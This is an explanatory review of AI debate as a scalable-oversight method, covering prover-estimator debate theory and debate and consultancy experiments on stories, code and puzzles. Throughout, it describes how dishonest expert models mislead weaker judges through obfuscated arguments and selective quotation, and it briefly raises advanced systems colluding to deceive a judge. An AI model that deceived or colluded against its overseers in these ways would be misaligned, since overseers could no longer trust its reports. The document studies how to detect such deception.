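A challenger could also cast doubt on a true answer, so the rewards have to discourage that too. Suppose the recommender correctly claims that most of 99 studies support a drug, because 66 of them do. The question is divided once, and the stakes are 1/16 for the first draw, 1/4 for the comparison and 1 for the person's verdict. The challenger might play in any of these ways:

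| What the challenger does | First draw | Comparison | Person's verdict | Recommender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Denies the majority, then tells the truth about each study | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Denies the majority and spreads doubt over the studies | 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

In the last row, the challenger has to claim that at least 17 of the 66 supporting studies are false, as in the earlier example with 99 papers. At least one of them therefore has a 26% chance of being false by the challenger's own figures. The recommender picks that study and a person confirms it. The challenger loses about four times as much by denying the truth as by admitting it.

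This works only if the stakes grow. A challenger can gain a little at the start by lying, but it must eventually contradict itself or a person, and by then it loses more than it gained.

### Which true arguments the protocol rejects

The protocol works for the 99 studies because no small amount of doubt about them can overturn the majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition *ρ*-stability. Suppose each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being judged wrongly. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, however the errors are combined,

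P(the conclusion comes out wrong) ≤ *ρ* · *ε*,

and this must hold for every *ε* greater than zero. The stakes grow by a factor of *ρ* in each round. This *ρ* is the same measure of sensitivity that Li and colleagues use in their protocol of random checks, and for the 66 supporting studies it is about 4.

A true argument might have 100 steps, all of which must be correct. If exactly one step, chosen at random, is judged wrongly, *ε* is only 1/100, but the conclusion comes out wrong every time, so the argument has a *ρ* of 100.

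With the stakes from the table, a challenger can deny this true conclusion and claim that one unknown step is false. The recommender picks a step, a person confirms it, and the challenger loses 0.01. It would have lost 0.0625 by admitting the truth, so it is better off lying. Setting *ρ* to 100 would make honesty a smaller loss than lying again, but the recommender would then earn only 1/10,000 for a correct answer, and the protocol would have no real advantage over checking a random step.

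The protocol rejects both the true argument and the obfuscated one, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety. A false answer fails even if its argument is unstable, but a true answer also fails unless the recommender can find at least one stable argument for it. For software, a stable argument might consist of enough tests to show that the program probably works, even if any single test proves little.

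Stability is most plausible where many uncertain pieces of evidence support a conclusion, as in empirical science or some legal disputes. For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that experts could write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and debate only the less exact claims. They don't know whether most important questions can be cleanly separated into these two kinds of claims.

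The recommender must also know the answer to every smaller claim it makes, a requirement the paper calls provability. An expert who knows only the main answer can't use the protocol to defend it.

### What the theorem promises

Let *d* be the number of times the experts divide the question. If the recommender can answer all the smaller claims and the argument is *ρ*-stable, an honest recommender earns at least

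1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>

on average, whatever the challenger does and however much computing power it has. In the example with 99 studies, this is the 0.0625 in the first row. For a recommender that is sometimes dishonest, some challenger can hold its average reward to at most

P(the recommender's answer is correct)/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> + *η*,

where *η* is a margin that shrinks as the challenger does more work. If the recommender answers correctly only 60% of the time, the example gives it at most 0.0375 plus *η*.

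The amount of work this challenger must do doesn't depend on how hard the flaw is to find. Its probabilities can be wrong for individual claims, as long as the recommender can't tell on average in which direction they are wrong. The proof starts with a challenger that considers all combinations equally likely, then corrects any pattern in its errors that the recommender could exploit. It shows that only a limited number of corrections are necessary.

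But nobody can carry out this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. It proves that a good challenger exists, though training still has to find one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the challenger several times for each update of the recommender, so that the recommender always faces an opponent that has adapted to it.

The bound on the challenger's size also grows exponentially with the number of parts in each question. With *q* parts, it includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, which is about a billion for ten parts. The examples with 99 studies and 100 steps are manageable only because their patterns of doubt are simple. In general, the recommender would have to divide a question into a few parts at a time, and each additional round reduces the reward for a correct answer. The theorem's claim that the two experts need comparable effort therefore holds only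 when *q* is small and fixed.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. A recommender trained this way should answer almost all of them correctly, but the judge may still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate. The protocol is therefore better suited to producing a training signal than to settling a single consumer decision.

### Replies and a correction

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol on the Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Beth Barnes admired the technical work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the difficulty had always been to accept long true arguments while rejecting long false ones, because one can avoid being deceived by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her 2020 post, and she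 found the words "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title somewhat misleading.

Her objection is hard to dismiss because the protocol rejects a true 100-step proof. It still improves on the earlier rules, under which the challenger lost to the false version 99% of the time. The July 2026 version of the paper keeps the title, but in it Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they "mitigate" the problem.

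That version also corrects an error in the original main theorem. The first definition of stability used the conditional probability of one claim given the answers to others. The corrected definition limits each claim's own probability of error and allows the errors to be related in any way. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake, repaired the proof and became co-authors.

In the forum discussion, Irving added that this protocol, like the 2018 one, needs two experts of similar ability, and acknowledged that systematic human errors could make the underlying argument unsafe before the protocol plays any part.

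Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the central empirical question their paper raises is how to use these ideas in training real language models. Irving thought the experiments since 2020 had been too weak statistically to detect obfuscated arguments at all. Barnes wanted well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate. She would count a method as successful only if the judges got the right answer with very high reliability, not if it merely beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

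## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the evidence

In several experiments, the judge is weaker than the experts because the judge has less access to the evidence. The experts study a picture or a story, and the judge sees only what they reveal, except in two of the studies, where the judge gets a few minutes with the story.

### A digit revealed pixel by pixel

Irving and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2018, without using language. They took images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two programs acted as experts and could see the image. The judge was an image classifier that couldn't. A debate went like this:

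1. One expert names the correct digit, and the other names a wrong one.
2. They take turns revealing one pixel each, until the judge has seen four or six.
3. The judge works out which of the two named digits fits the revealed pixels better, and that expert wins.

The experts could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't alter them. The judge had learned beforehand to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen pixels. The experts had no training and picked each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations of the game, using the judge to evaluate the outcomes. For each image, the liar tried all nine wrong digits and won if any of them convinced the judge.

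| How the judge got the pixels | Right with six pixels | Right with four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 59.4% | 48.2% |
| Debate, liar not tied to one digit | 74.4% | 59.7% |
| Debate, liar tied to one digit | 88.9% | 85.2% |

The first and last rows aren't quite comparable, because the judge chooses among ten digits in the first and between two in the last. In the middle row, the judge still chooses among all ten, and any wrong guess counts as a win for the liar. Debate improves accuracy in that row by 15 and 11.5 percentage points, even though a liar picks half the pixels. Irving and colleagues considered it crucial to commit the liar to one digit, because otherwise the liar can change the lie to suit the pixels already shown.

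The lies that still worked mostly involved passing another digit off as an 8 or a 9. A 5, for example, could pass for an 8. The honest expert could have disproved this by showing a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules only let experts show pixels from the actual digit's strokes.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a photograph hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog. Each expert could reveal one pixel. In informal games, they found it extremely difficult to lie. One pixel is useful because an expert who disputes a claim about a pixel's colour can settle it by revealing that pixel, and an expert who doesn't reveal it effectively concedes the claim.

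### Written arguments about a story

Later experiments used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Most of the texts are science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, so a judge can't answer from general knowledge.

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for either a right or a wrong answer. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. Writers earned a $0.10 bonus whenever a judge accepted their argument for a right answer, and $0.50 for a wrong answer, which is harder to defend.

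The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. They always had the story, and in some conditions they also had the quotations, or both the quotations and the arguments. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that passed both of the study's tests for being tempting. On these questions, workers were right 68.0% of the time with only the story and 73.3% when they also had the quotations. Adding the arguments did not raise accuracy further, with workers right 71.7% of the time.

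These writers never responded to each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a counter-argument to each argument. The researchers chose the best 16 of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes per decision. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% with the arguments and 72.2% with the counter-arguments. None of these differences was statistically significant. Poor writing probably wasn't why the arguments didn't help, because two readers gave a sample of them an average of more than 7 out of 10.

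### People debating before people

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) suspected that judges who could skim the story had paid little attention to the arguments. Their own judges never saw the story. The 19 participants served as both experts and judges, and 12 of them were members of New York University's debate team.

Two experts defended opposite answers in writing. After each round, the judge could ask questions, stated a probability for each answer, and decided whether to continue. The experts never knew which speech would be their last, so any lie might still meet a reply. The judge's score was

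log<sub>2</sub>(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge continued. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Consultants had randomly assigned answers and could write twice as much per round.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge is right | 84% | 74% |
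| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of the story revealed | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

Judges were more accurate in debates than in consultancy, and needed less time and evidence. In consultancy, they would have scored better on average by saying 50% at the start and stopping there.

The difference in accuracy was narrowly statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). Michael and colleagues added consultancy about four months after the debates began, and the group of participants had changed by then. When they adjusted for differences between judges, the *p*-value rose to 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

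Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, the judge failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in debate, the honest expert failed to use important evidence from the story. These percentages are rough, since each condition produced only about 25 wrong verdicts.

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the expert, with human judges. The judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is not a significant difference. As a consultant, GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges chose the right answer 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. A debater is of little use to the judge if it can't find the passages that damage its opponent's case, and GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people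 did. In debates, 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations.

Obfuscated arguments weren't a significant problem here, though they had caused trouble in the physics debates at OpenAI, where the experts had no source text to quote.

### Language models as experts

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got a clear improvement with AI experts. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo defended opposite answers for three rounds, writing simultaneously. Each debater's argument could be up to 150 words long and a consultant's up to 300, so that judges read about the same amount in both arrangements. In the main test with people, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

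| What the judge received | Model judge is right | Human judges are right |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the 48% suggests that the model judge didn't remember these stories from its training. A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. The result of the comparison between debate and consultancy also held for model judges on a larger set of 400 questions.

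Pooling several human verdicts on the same question raised the accuracy of debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%, so most errors were not shared by all the judges of a question. This is encouraging for developers who want a training signal, but these experts had not trained against the judges and so had little chance to find the errors that judges share.

### How verified quotations work

These experiments depend on the judge being able to trust some of what the experts reveal. Michael and colleagues highlighted text that came word for word from the story. Khan and colleagues had the experts put quotations between special markers. A program then checked whether each quotation matched the story word for word, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labelled it as verified or unverified. Judges were instructed to trust only verified quotations, though model judges sometimes believed unverified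 ones.

Suppose the question is whether a captain trusts the ship's robot. If an expert invents the line "I never trusted that machine", the program labels it "unverified". But if the captain really says this and admits on the next page that he was joking, the expert can quote the line and leave out the admission. The program checks only the wording of quotes, so the opposing expert has to find the admission.

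Without such a check, a dishonest expert could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not tell. Khan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo as both expert and judge. The judge was least accurate when the experts could only argue, more accurate when they could argue and quote, and much more accurate still when they could only quote. Letting the experts add their own words to the quotes therefore helped the dishonest expert more than the honest one. Khan and colleagues allowed both arguments and quotes in their main experiments because that is closer to how people use language models.

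### Why more persuasive experts produced more accurate judges

A developer who supervises a stronger model doesn't know the right answers, so Khan and colleagues wanted to measure debating skill without using them. They had different experts debate each other, swapped the sides, and counted how often the judge chose each expert's answer. From these results they calculated Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two experts have ratings *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub>, the first should win a share of debates equal to

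1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>2</sub> − *E*<sub>1</sub>)/400</sup>).

An expert with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

The study compared 20 experts, built from four models. Some used best-of-*N*, in which the expert writes *N* versions of an argument and another model picks the most persuasive. Like the judge, that model hasn't read the story. Other experts revised their arguments after reading criticism from another model. Neither method involved training the expert.

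Khan and colleagues then calculated separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers, this time using the answer key. Experts were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for experts with higher overall ratings. When two copies of one model debate, their general skill cancels out, leaving only the advantage of the right answer. By the rating formula, a judge will be right 57% of the time with a 50-point advantage and 76% with a 200-point one. On questions that hadn't been part of the tournament, the judge's accuracy did rise with the experts' overall rating.

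The likely reason is that skilled experts make better use of the story. Stronger experts used more and longer verified quotations, and a story usually contains more support for the right answer than for the wrong one. In consultancy, accuracy instead fell as *N* increased. Consultants became relatively more convincing when they defended wrong answers, and they had no opponent to quote the passages they left out.

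This evidence for the truth advantage comes from mild conditions. Choosing the best of 16 drafts exploits a judge's weaknesses much less than training does. The models had also been trained to be honest and helpful, and some gave up when they had to defend a wrong answer, so part of the advantage may come from their being bad at lying. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

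The ratings also depend on the judge. The link between skill and accuracy was weaker when a model other than the judge selected the drafts. As expected, human judges were less accurate with two lower-rated experts than with GPT-4-Turbo. But they were about equally accurate with those two experts, although the ratings from model judges placed them 139 points apart.

### Better evidence or better scrutiny

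Debate might help in these experiments because the opponent finds a passage that the other expert has reason to hide, or because it exposes bad reasoning. Only the first would be expected, because experiments with verified quotations come close to the situation in Milgrom and Roberts's theory, where opposing experts reveal enough for even a naive judge to decide correctly.

Much of the evidence points to the first explanation:

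- In the 2022 experiments, quotations helped judges and arguments did not.
- With model judges, Khan and colleagues got their best results from quotations alone.
- Of the 16 human judges who answered their survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.
- In 67% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the honest expert had used the available evidence poorly.
- Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, so further rebuttals didn't help them.

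Khan and colleagues had also found no general improvement in earlier tests where nothing was hidden from the judge.

But the amount of evidence can't be the whole explanation. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted more new text per round than the two debaters together, but their judges still did worse. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it, even if nobody quotes anything.

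One way to separate the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of the exchange between the experts is to let the judge read a consultancy for each answer, in which neither expert responds to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested this with experts trained on QuALITY. The judge was nearly as accurate as with debate on easy questions (82.2% against 82.5%) and somewhat less accurate on hard ones (62.0% against 65.7%). Most of the gain over a single consultant came from hearing both sides, and the rest came from the exchange.

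### What assigned positions do to consultancy

Michael and colleagues had consultants defend the wrong answer half the time, which made a large difference to judges' accuracy. Judges were right 74% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time with dishonest consultants. Assuming an even split between honest and dishonest consultants, judges were right about 88% of the time with honest ones.

Now suppose the consultants choose their own answers and are right with probability *q*, while the judges behave as before. The judges are then right with probability

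0.88*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*),

which reaches the 84% of debate when *q* is about 0.86. An expert who has read the story might well do better than that. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, a model with access to the story was right 92.5% of the time, so a user who simply asked it for the answer would have done better than either kind of judge did with debate.

That would work only if the model reported what it believed, which a user can't take for granted. Debate also gives experts a stronger reason to be honest. In the human debates, experts won 84% of the time when defending the right answer and 16% when defending the wrong one, a difference of 68 percentage points. In consultancy, the figures were 88% and 40%, a difference of 48 points. Consultancy still favours honesty, so these experiments aren't grounds for dismissing Roger's argument for open consultancy.

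### Later versions of the design

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with other models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises their results, together with those of Michael and Khan, as showing that judges do worse with consultancy than with debate if the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) modelled its debates on the 2024 experiments and varied the strength of both the experts and the judge. The results suggest that a model specialised in oversight may remain effective against extremely persuasive experts. The pattern on QuALITY was similar. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, making the experts or the judge stronger changed little. The setup assumes that the two experts really oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

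The design has thus remained in use with newer models, but the best-known figures still come from GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, which are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Newer models may be better both at finding the decisive passage and at explaining it away.

The main limitation of this design is that it creates only an information gap, which a stronger model wouldn't change. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats the 2024 experiments' warning that QuALITY can reveal only so much about debate, because the debaters have privileged access to the text and their quotations are verified. To study a reasoning gap, researchers including Elasky and colleagues let the judge see the whole problem.

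## Experiments in which the judge sees the whole problem

In the experiments where the story was hidden from the judge, an expert could win by quoting a single line from it. When the judge has the whole problem from the start, the experts have no new facts to offer. An expert can point to a mistaken step, but the judge could already see that step and still has to work out whether it is mistaken.

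The test is also harder because the judge can try to solve the problem without help. Judges asked about a story they haven't read do little better than guessing, so almost any honest help raises their accuracy. With a mathematics problem, a judge may reach the correct solution alone and then abandon it after hearing a convincing wrong argument. Debate therefore has to produce more accurate judgments than both consultancy and the judge working alone.

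### Nine sets of questions

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad study of this kind. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and gave every question one right and one wrong answer. In three datasets, the judge couldn't see a text that the experts could. In five others, which covered subjects such as school mathematics, formal logic and graduate-level science, the judge saw everything the experts saw. The ninth used images that everyone could see. In one mathematics question, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the judge has to decide which of two short programs correctly calculates how many hours she needs to read 120 pages.

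The experts were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Four models took turns as judge, including Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and Kenton and colleagues call this a weak baseline. The comparison with a judge who simply answered the question was less favourable. On the five text datasets with nothing hidden, the results were:

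| Judge | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (*p* = 0.10) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the experts) | Less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the experts. Debate produced a small gain in one of those rows and no significant difference in the other. A *p*-value of 0.037 for one of four judges is weak evidence. Debate also made no significant difference on the image questions.

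Several changes to the setup also failed to help. Judges did about as well after one round as after three, and choosing the most persuasive of four drafts didn't raise their accuracy. Asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict either made no difference or made them worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge that does its own reasoning pays less attention to the experts' better reasoning. They also point out that developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, so judging a debate is an unfamiliar task. Training models to judge might improve the results.

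The study's findings on the advantage of arguing for the truth are also less encouraging than those of the story experiments. Experts often did better when they defended the right answer, but this advantage grew with their skill only when the judge couldn't see the text. When the judge could see everything, stronger and weaker experts were about equally persuasive, and the choice of experts had less effect on the judge's accuracy.

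### When the expert chooses the answer

Kenton and colleagues also looked at debates and consultancies in which the expert defended the answer it would have given if asked directly. In the consultancies of this kind, called open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one (*a* and *b* were nearly equal, in the notation used earlier). Training on these verdicts could therefore reinforce the model's existing mistakes.

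This doesn't quite show that honesty brings no reward. A capable model makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, so the wrong answers came from harder questions than the right ones. An expert deciding whether to lie chooses between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and there the right answer may still have an advantage.

Adding an opponent made the judge more accurate when the expert had chosen the wrong answer and less accurate when it had chosen the right one. On questions with nothing hidden from the judge, the two effects roughly cancelled out for the strongest judge, while weaker judges were less accurate with debate than with open consultancy. Part of the loss in accuracy came from the rules, which required the opponent to attack the expert's answer even when it was right. Kenton and colleagues suggested letting both experts choose their positions, so that they could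 agree.

### A challenger who may agree

Elasky and colleagues adopted that suggestion in May 2026. Their recommender and challenger are copies of one model, and a weaker model judges. This setup resembles Christiano's scheme, except that the challenger may agree with the recommender and neither expert receives a reward.

The tasks were 976 competition programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. A program was correct if it passed a set of hidden tests, and a puzzle solution was correct if every cell of the grid was correct. The main comparison was with open consultancy, in which the recommender defends its solution without a challenger.

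Ordinary accuracy would flatter a judge who accepts everything, so Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1. Let *A* be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, *R* the number of wrong solutions the judge rejects, and *E* the number of errors of either kind. Macro-F1 is the average of

2*A* / (2*A* + *E*) and 2*R* / (2*R* + *E*).

If 61 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts them all gets an F1 score of 0.76 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, so this judge scores 0.38, compared with 1 for a perfect judge.

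The experiment used five pairs of models. For Qwen and gpt-oss, the number in the name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Experts | Judge | Task | Experts solve alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
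| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two changes are not. The experiment was too small to reliably detect gains below about three to five points, so debate may have helped the last two judges slightly.

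More computation doesn't seem to explain the gains, at least for programming. Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants instead of one. This made no significant difference to the judge of the larger Qwen model and made the judge of the smaller one worse.

In one programming problem, a challenger helped the judge reject a faulty program. The program had to build a tree, a branching structure in which each point except the first hangs from another. Each point has a count, which includes itself and every point below it, and the counts must add up to a given total. With three points, the lowest possible total is 5, when two points hang directly from the first (3 + 1 + 1). The recommender's program rejected only totals below 3, so it would claim to build impossible trees with totals of 3 and 4. Without a challenger, the judge tried the examples in the problem statement and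 a trivial case, then accepted the program. When a challenger pointed out the correct minimum, the judge derived it again, tried a new input and rejected the program.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted

In the three pairings where debate helped, almost all of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. The share of all verdicts in which the judge accepted a wrong solution fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. That understates the effect, because most solutions were correct and the judge couldn't make this error on them. The table below shows the share of correct solutions and the share of wrong solutions that each judge accepted, calculated from the published error rates. The figures are approximate because the two arrangements didn't always cover the same solutions.

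| Experts | Correct accepted, consultancy | Correct accepted, debate | Wrong accepted, consultancy | Wrong accepted, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 100% | 49% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 99% | 70% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 95% | 95% | 61% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 93% | 95% | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 84% | 88% | 38% | 43% |

These percentages are estimates of *a* and *b*. With Claude Opus, the gap between them doubles from 0.26 to 0.52, so debate would give experts about twice the incentive to be honest. But judges still accepted between a fifth and a half of the wrong solutions, and nobody had trained the experts to find the falsehoods most likely to convince a judge.

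The table also shows the risk of a one-sided explanation, which helped the judge understand correct solutions but also made wrong ones more convincing. Elasky and colleagues also tested the judge with only the solution, without the recommender's defence. With Claude Opus, adding the defence cut wrongful rejections from 21.0% of verdicts to 2.5%, but raised wrongful acceptances from 16.0% to 27.7%.

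In *When does debate help a weak judge*, a forum post updated in June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal responded to a researcher who suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate. Consultancy judges accept more often, and macro-F1 penalises lopsided verdicts even when they are no less informative. Elasky and colleagues calculated that, for the larger Qwen model, switching to debate would have raised macro-F1 by only about one point if the judges had guessed at random while accepting as often as the real judges did. The observed gain was 14 points. Ordinary accuracy also rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three successful pairings.

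They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, a measure from medical testing that is zero for random guessing. In this experiment it equals *a* − *b*, the reward for honesty, and all three gains held up when measured this way. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025), by Sudhir and colleagues, similarly compares protocols by how much each one rewards truth over falsehood. It also separates the two purposes described earlier, training a model to be honest and catching false statements when it answers.

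### When the challenger has something to add

Elasky and colleagues looked for what separated the three successful pairings from the other two. All five models were better at checking solutions than at writing them. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems and judged 76% to 91% of the solutions correctly, so this difference in ability couldn't explain why only three judges benefited from debate.

Two other conditions did match the results. The challenger has to classify solutions better than the judge does alone, and the judge has to check the challenger's claims. The table below gives the challenger's macro-F1, calculated from the published error rates. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

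| Experts | Challenger's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1 alone | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.90 | 0.72 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 67% | 53% |

The gpt-oss judge was already better than its challenger at telling correct programs from wrong ones, so following the challenger more closely would have made its judgments less accurate.

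The second condition concerns how the judge handles an objection. Without a challenger, the gpt-oss judge usually traced the program itself. With one, it mostly summarised the experts' claims and decided between them. In one problem, the correct output for an input of 0 was 1, but the program printed 4. The challenger warned that the program would fail on this input but wrongly said it would print 0. The judge then wrote in a table that the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. The program had no such rule, as tracing three lines of code would have shown. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

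Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show whether either is enough by itself. A judge who checks carefully might gain nothing from a poor challenger, and a good challenger might help even a judge who believes it without checking.

The judges seem to have followed the challenger closely. In the successful pairings, their macro-F1 came within three points of the challenger's. The June post also gives the judges' recall on the programming problems, roughly the share of cases a judge classified correctly. For the larger Qwen model, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the challenger was right and 0.47 when the challenger was wrong. The challenger tends to err on hard problems, which would lower the judge's score anyway, but Elasky and colleagues still wrote that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the challenger's opinion.

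That is hard to reconcile with a judge who checks 98% of the time. One explanation is that the checking rates cover only correct verdicts, so they exclude cases where the challenger misled the judge. Another is that a judge can work through an example and still accept the challenger's interpretation of it. The rates also rely on labels from another AI model, Claude Opus, which read 51 to 89 verdicts for each figure, and no human verified its labels. The fall from 82% to 31% is too large to be a sampling accident, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

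If the judge mostly repeats the challenger's opinion, a user could skip the judge and ask the challenger directly. This would have worked about as well here because the challengers had no reward for misleading anyone. Their instructions described the exchange as a collaborative review and told them to agree with any reasonable solution. If the challenger were rewarded for winning, a judge who doesn't check its objections would be of little use.

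### One critique was enough

Elasky and colleagues also compared full debates with debates that stopped after the challenger's opening statement. Adding the rebuttals changed 1 of 120 verdicts for Gemini, 7 of 119 for Claude Opus and 36 of 976 for the larger Qwen model. The changes went in both directions, and none of the three judges became significantly better or worse.

The judge of the smaller Qwen model was less steady. After the rebuttals, it switched from rejection to acceptance in 104 cases and from acceptance to rejection in 28, but its error rate hardly changed. Hearing more from the recommender made this judge more likely to accept a solution, whether or not it was correct.

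Dropping the rebuttals also cut the cost of a debate on one puzzle from about $1.55 to $0.76 with Claude Opus, and from $0.49 to $0.13 with Gemini. For a user who wants a verdict now, the sensible procedure in these domains is therefore one solution, one critique and one judgement. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, where experts can learn to make better use of them.

Earlier research cited by Elasky and colleagues suggested that a single critique can help people. In experiments by William Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and Nat McAleese and colleagues in 2024, critiques written by AI models helped human evaluators find flaws in summaries and in computer code, though the models also reported problems that didn't exist. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so a stronger model doesn't automatically make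 the judge's work easier.

In the 2026 experiments, challengers also invented problems more often with code than with puzzles. They objected to a correct solution in 3.0% to 10.7% of all programming cases and 0.8% to 1.7% of puzzle cases. Anyone can test a proposed puzzle rule against several example grids, but a challenger going through a program line by line can leave out one update to a variable and convincingly describe a failure that never happens. In one debate, the recommender pointed out such an omission and the challenger repeated the same faulty account.

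### How much the gain depends on the judge

The gain of 14 points for the larger Qwen model depended partly on the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to work through an example, to treat the recommender's defence as biased, and to reject a program only if it could name an input that failed. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and similar instructions, results improved with consultancy and stayed about the same with debate. They also tried the 122B model as the judge, making it as strong as the experts.

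| Judge | Gain from debate, original instructions | Gain from debate, simpler instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 3.3 points | 1.9 points (not significant) |

In all four cases, the judge scored between 0.83 and 0.85 with debate and between 0.69 and 0.82 with consultancy. Debate seems to bring the judge up to roughly the challenger's level, so the gain depends mostly on how well the judge would have done without it. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing, so they give the overall range as 7 to 16 points.

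Surprisingly, instructions to be sceptical made the consultancy judge worse. In debates where both experts correctly endorsed a program, Elasky and colleagues found that the judge invented failures to justify rejecting it. It once claimed that a line of code would corrupt the program's data in a case that the line above explicitly excluded. However, simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because it more often returned verdicts in an unreadable format.

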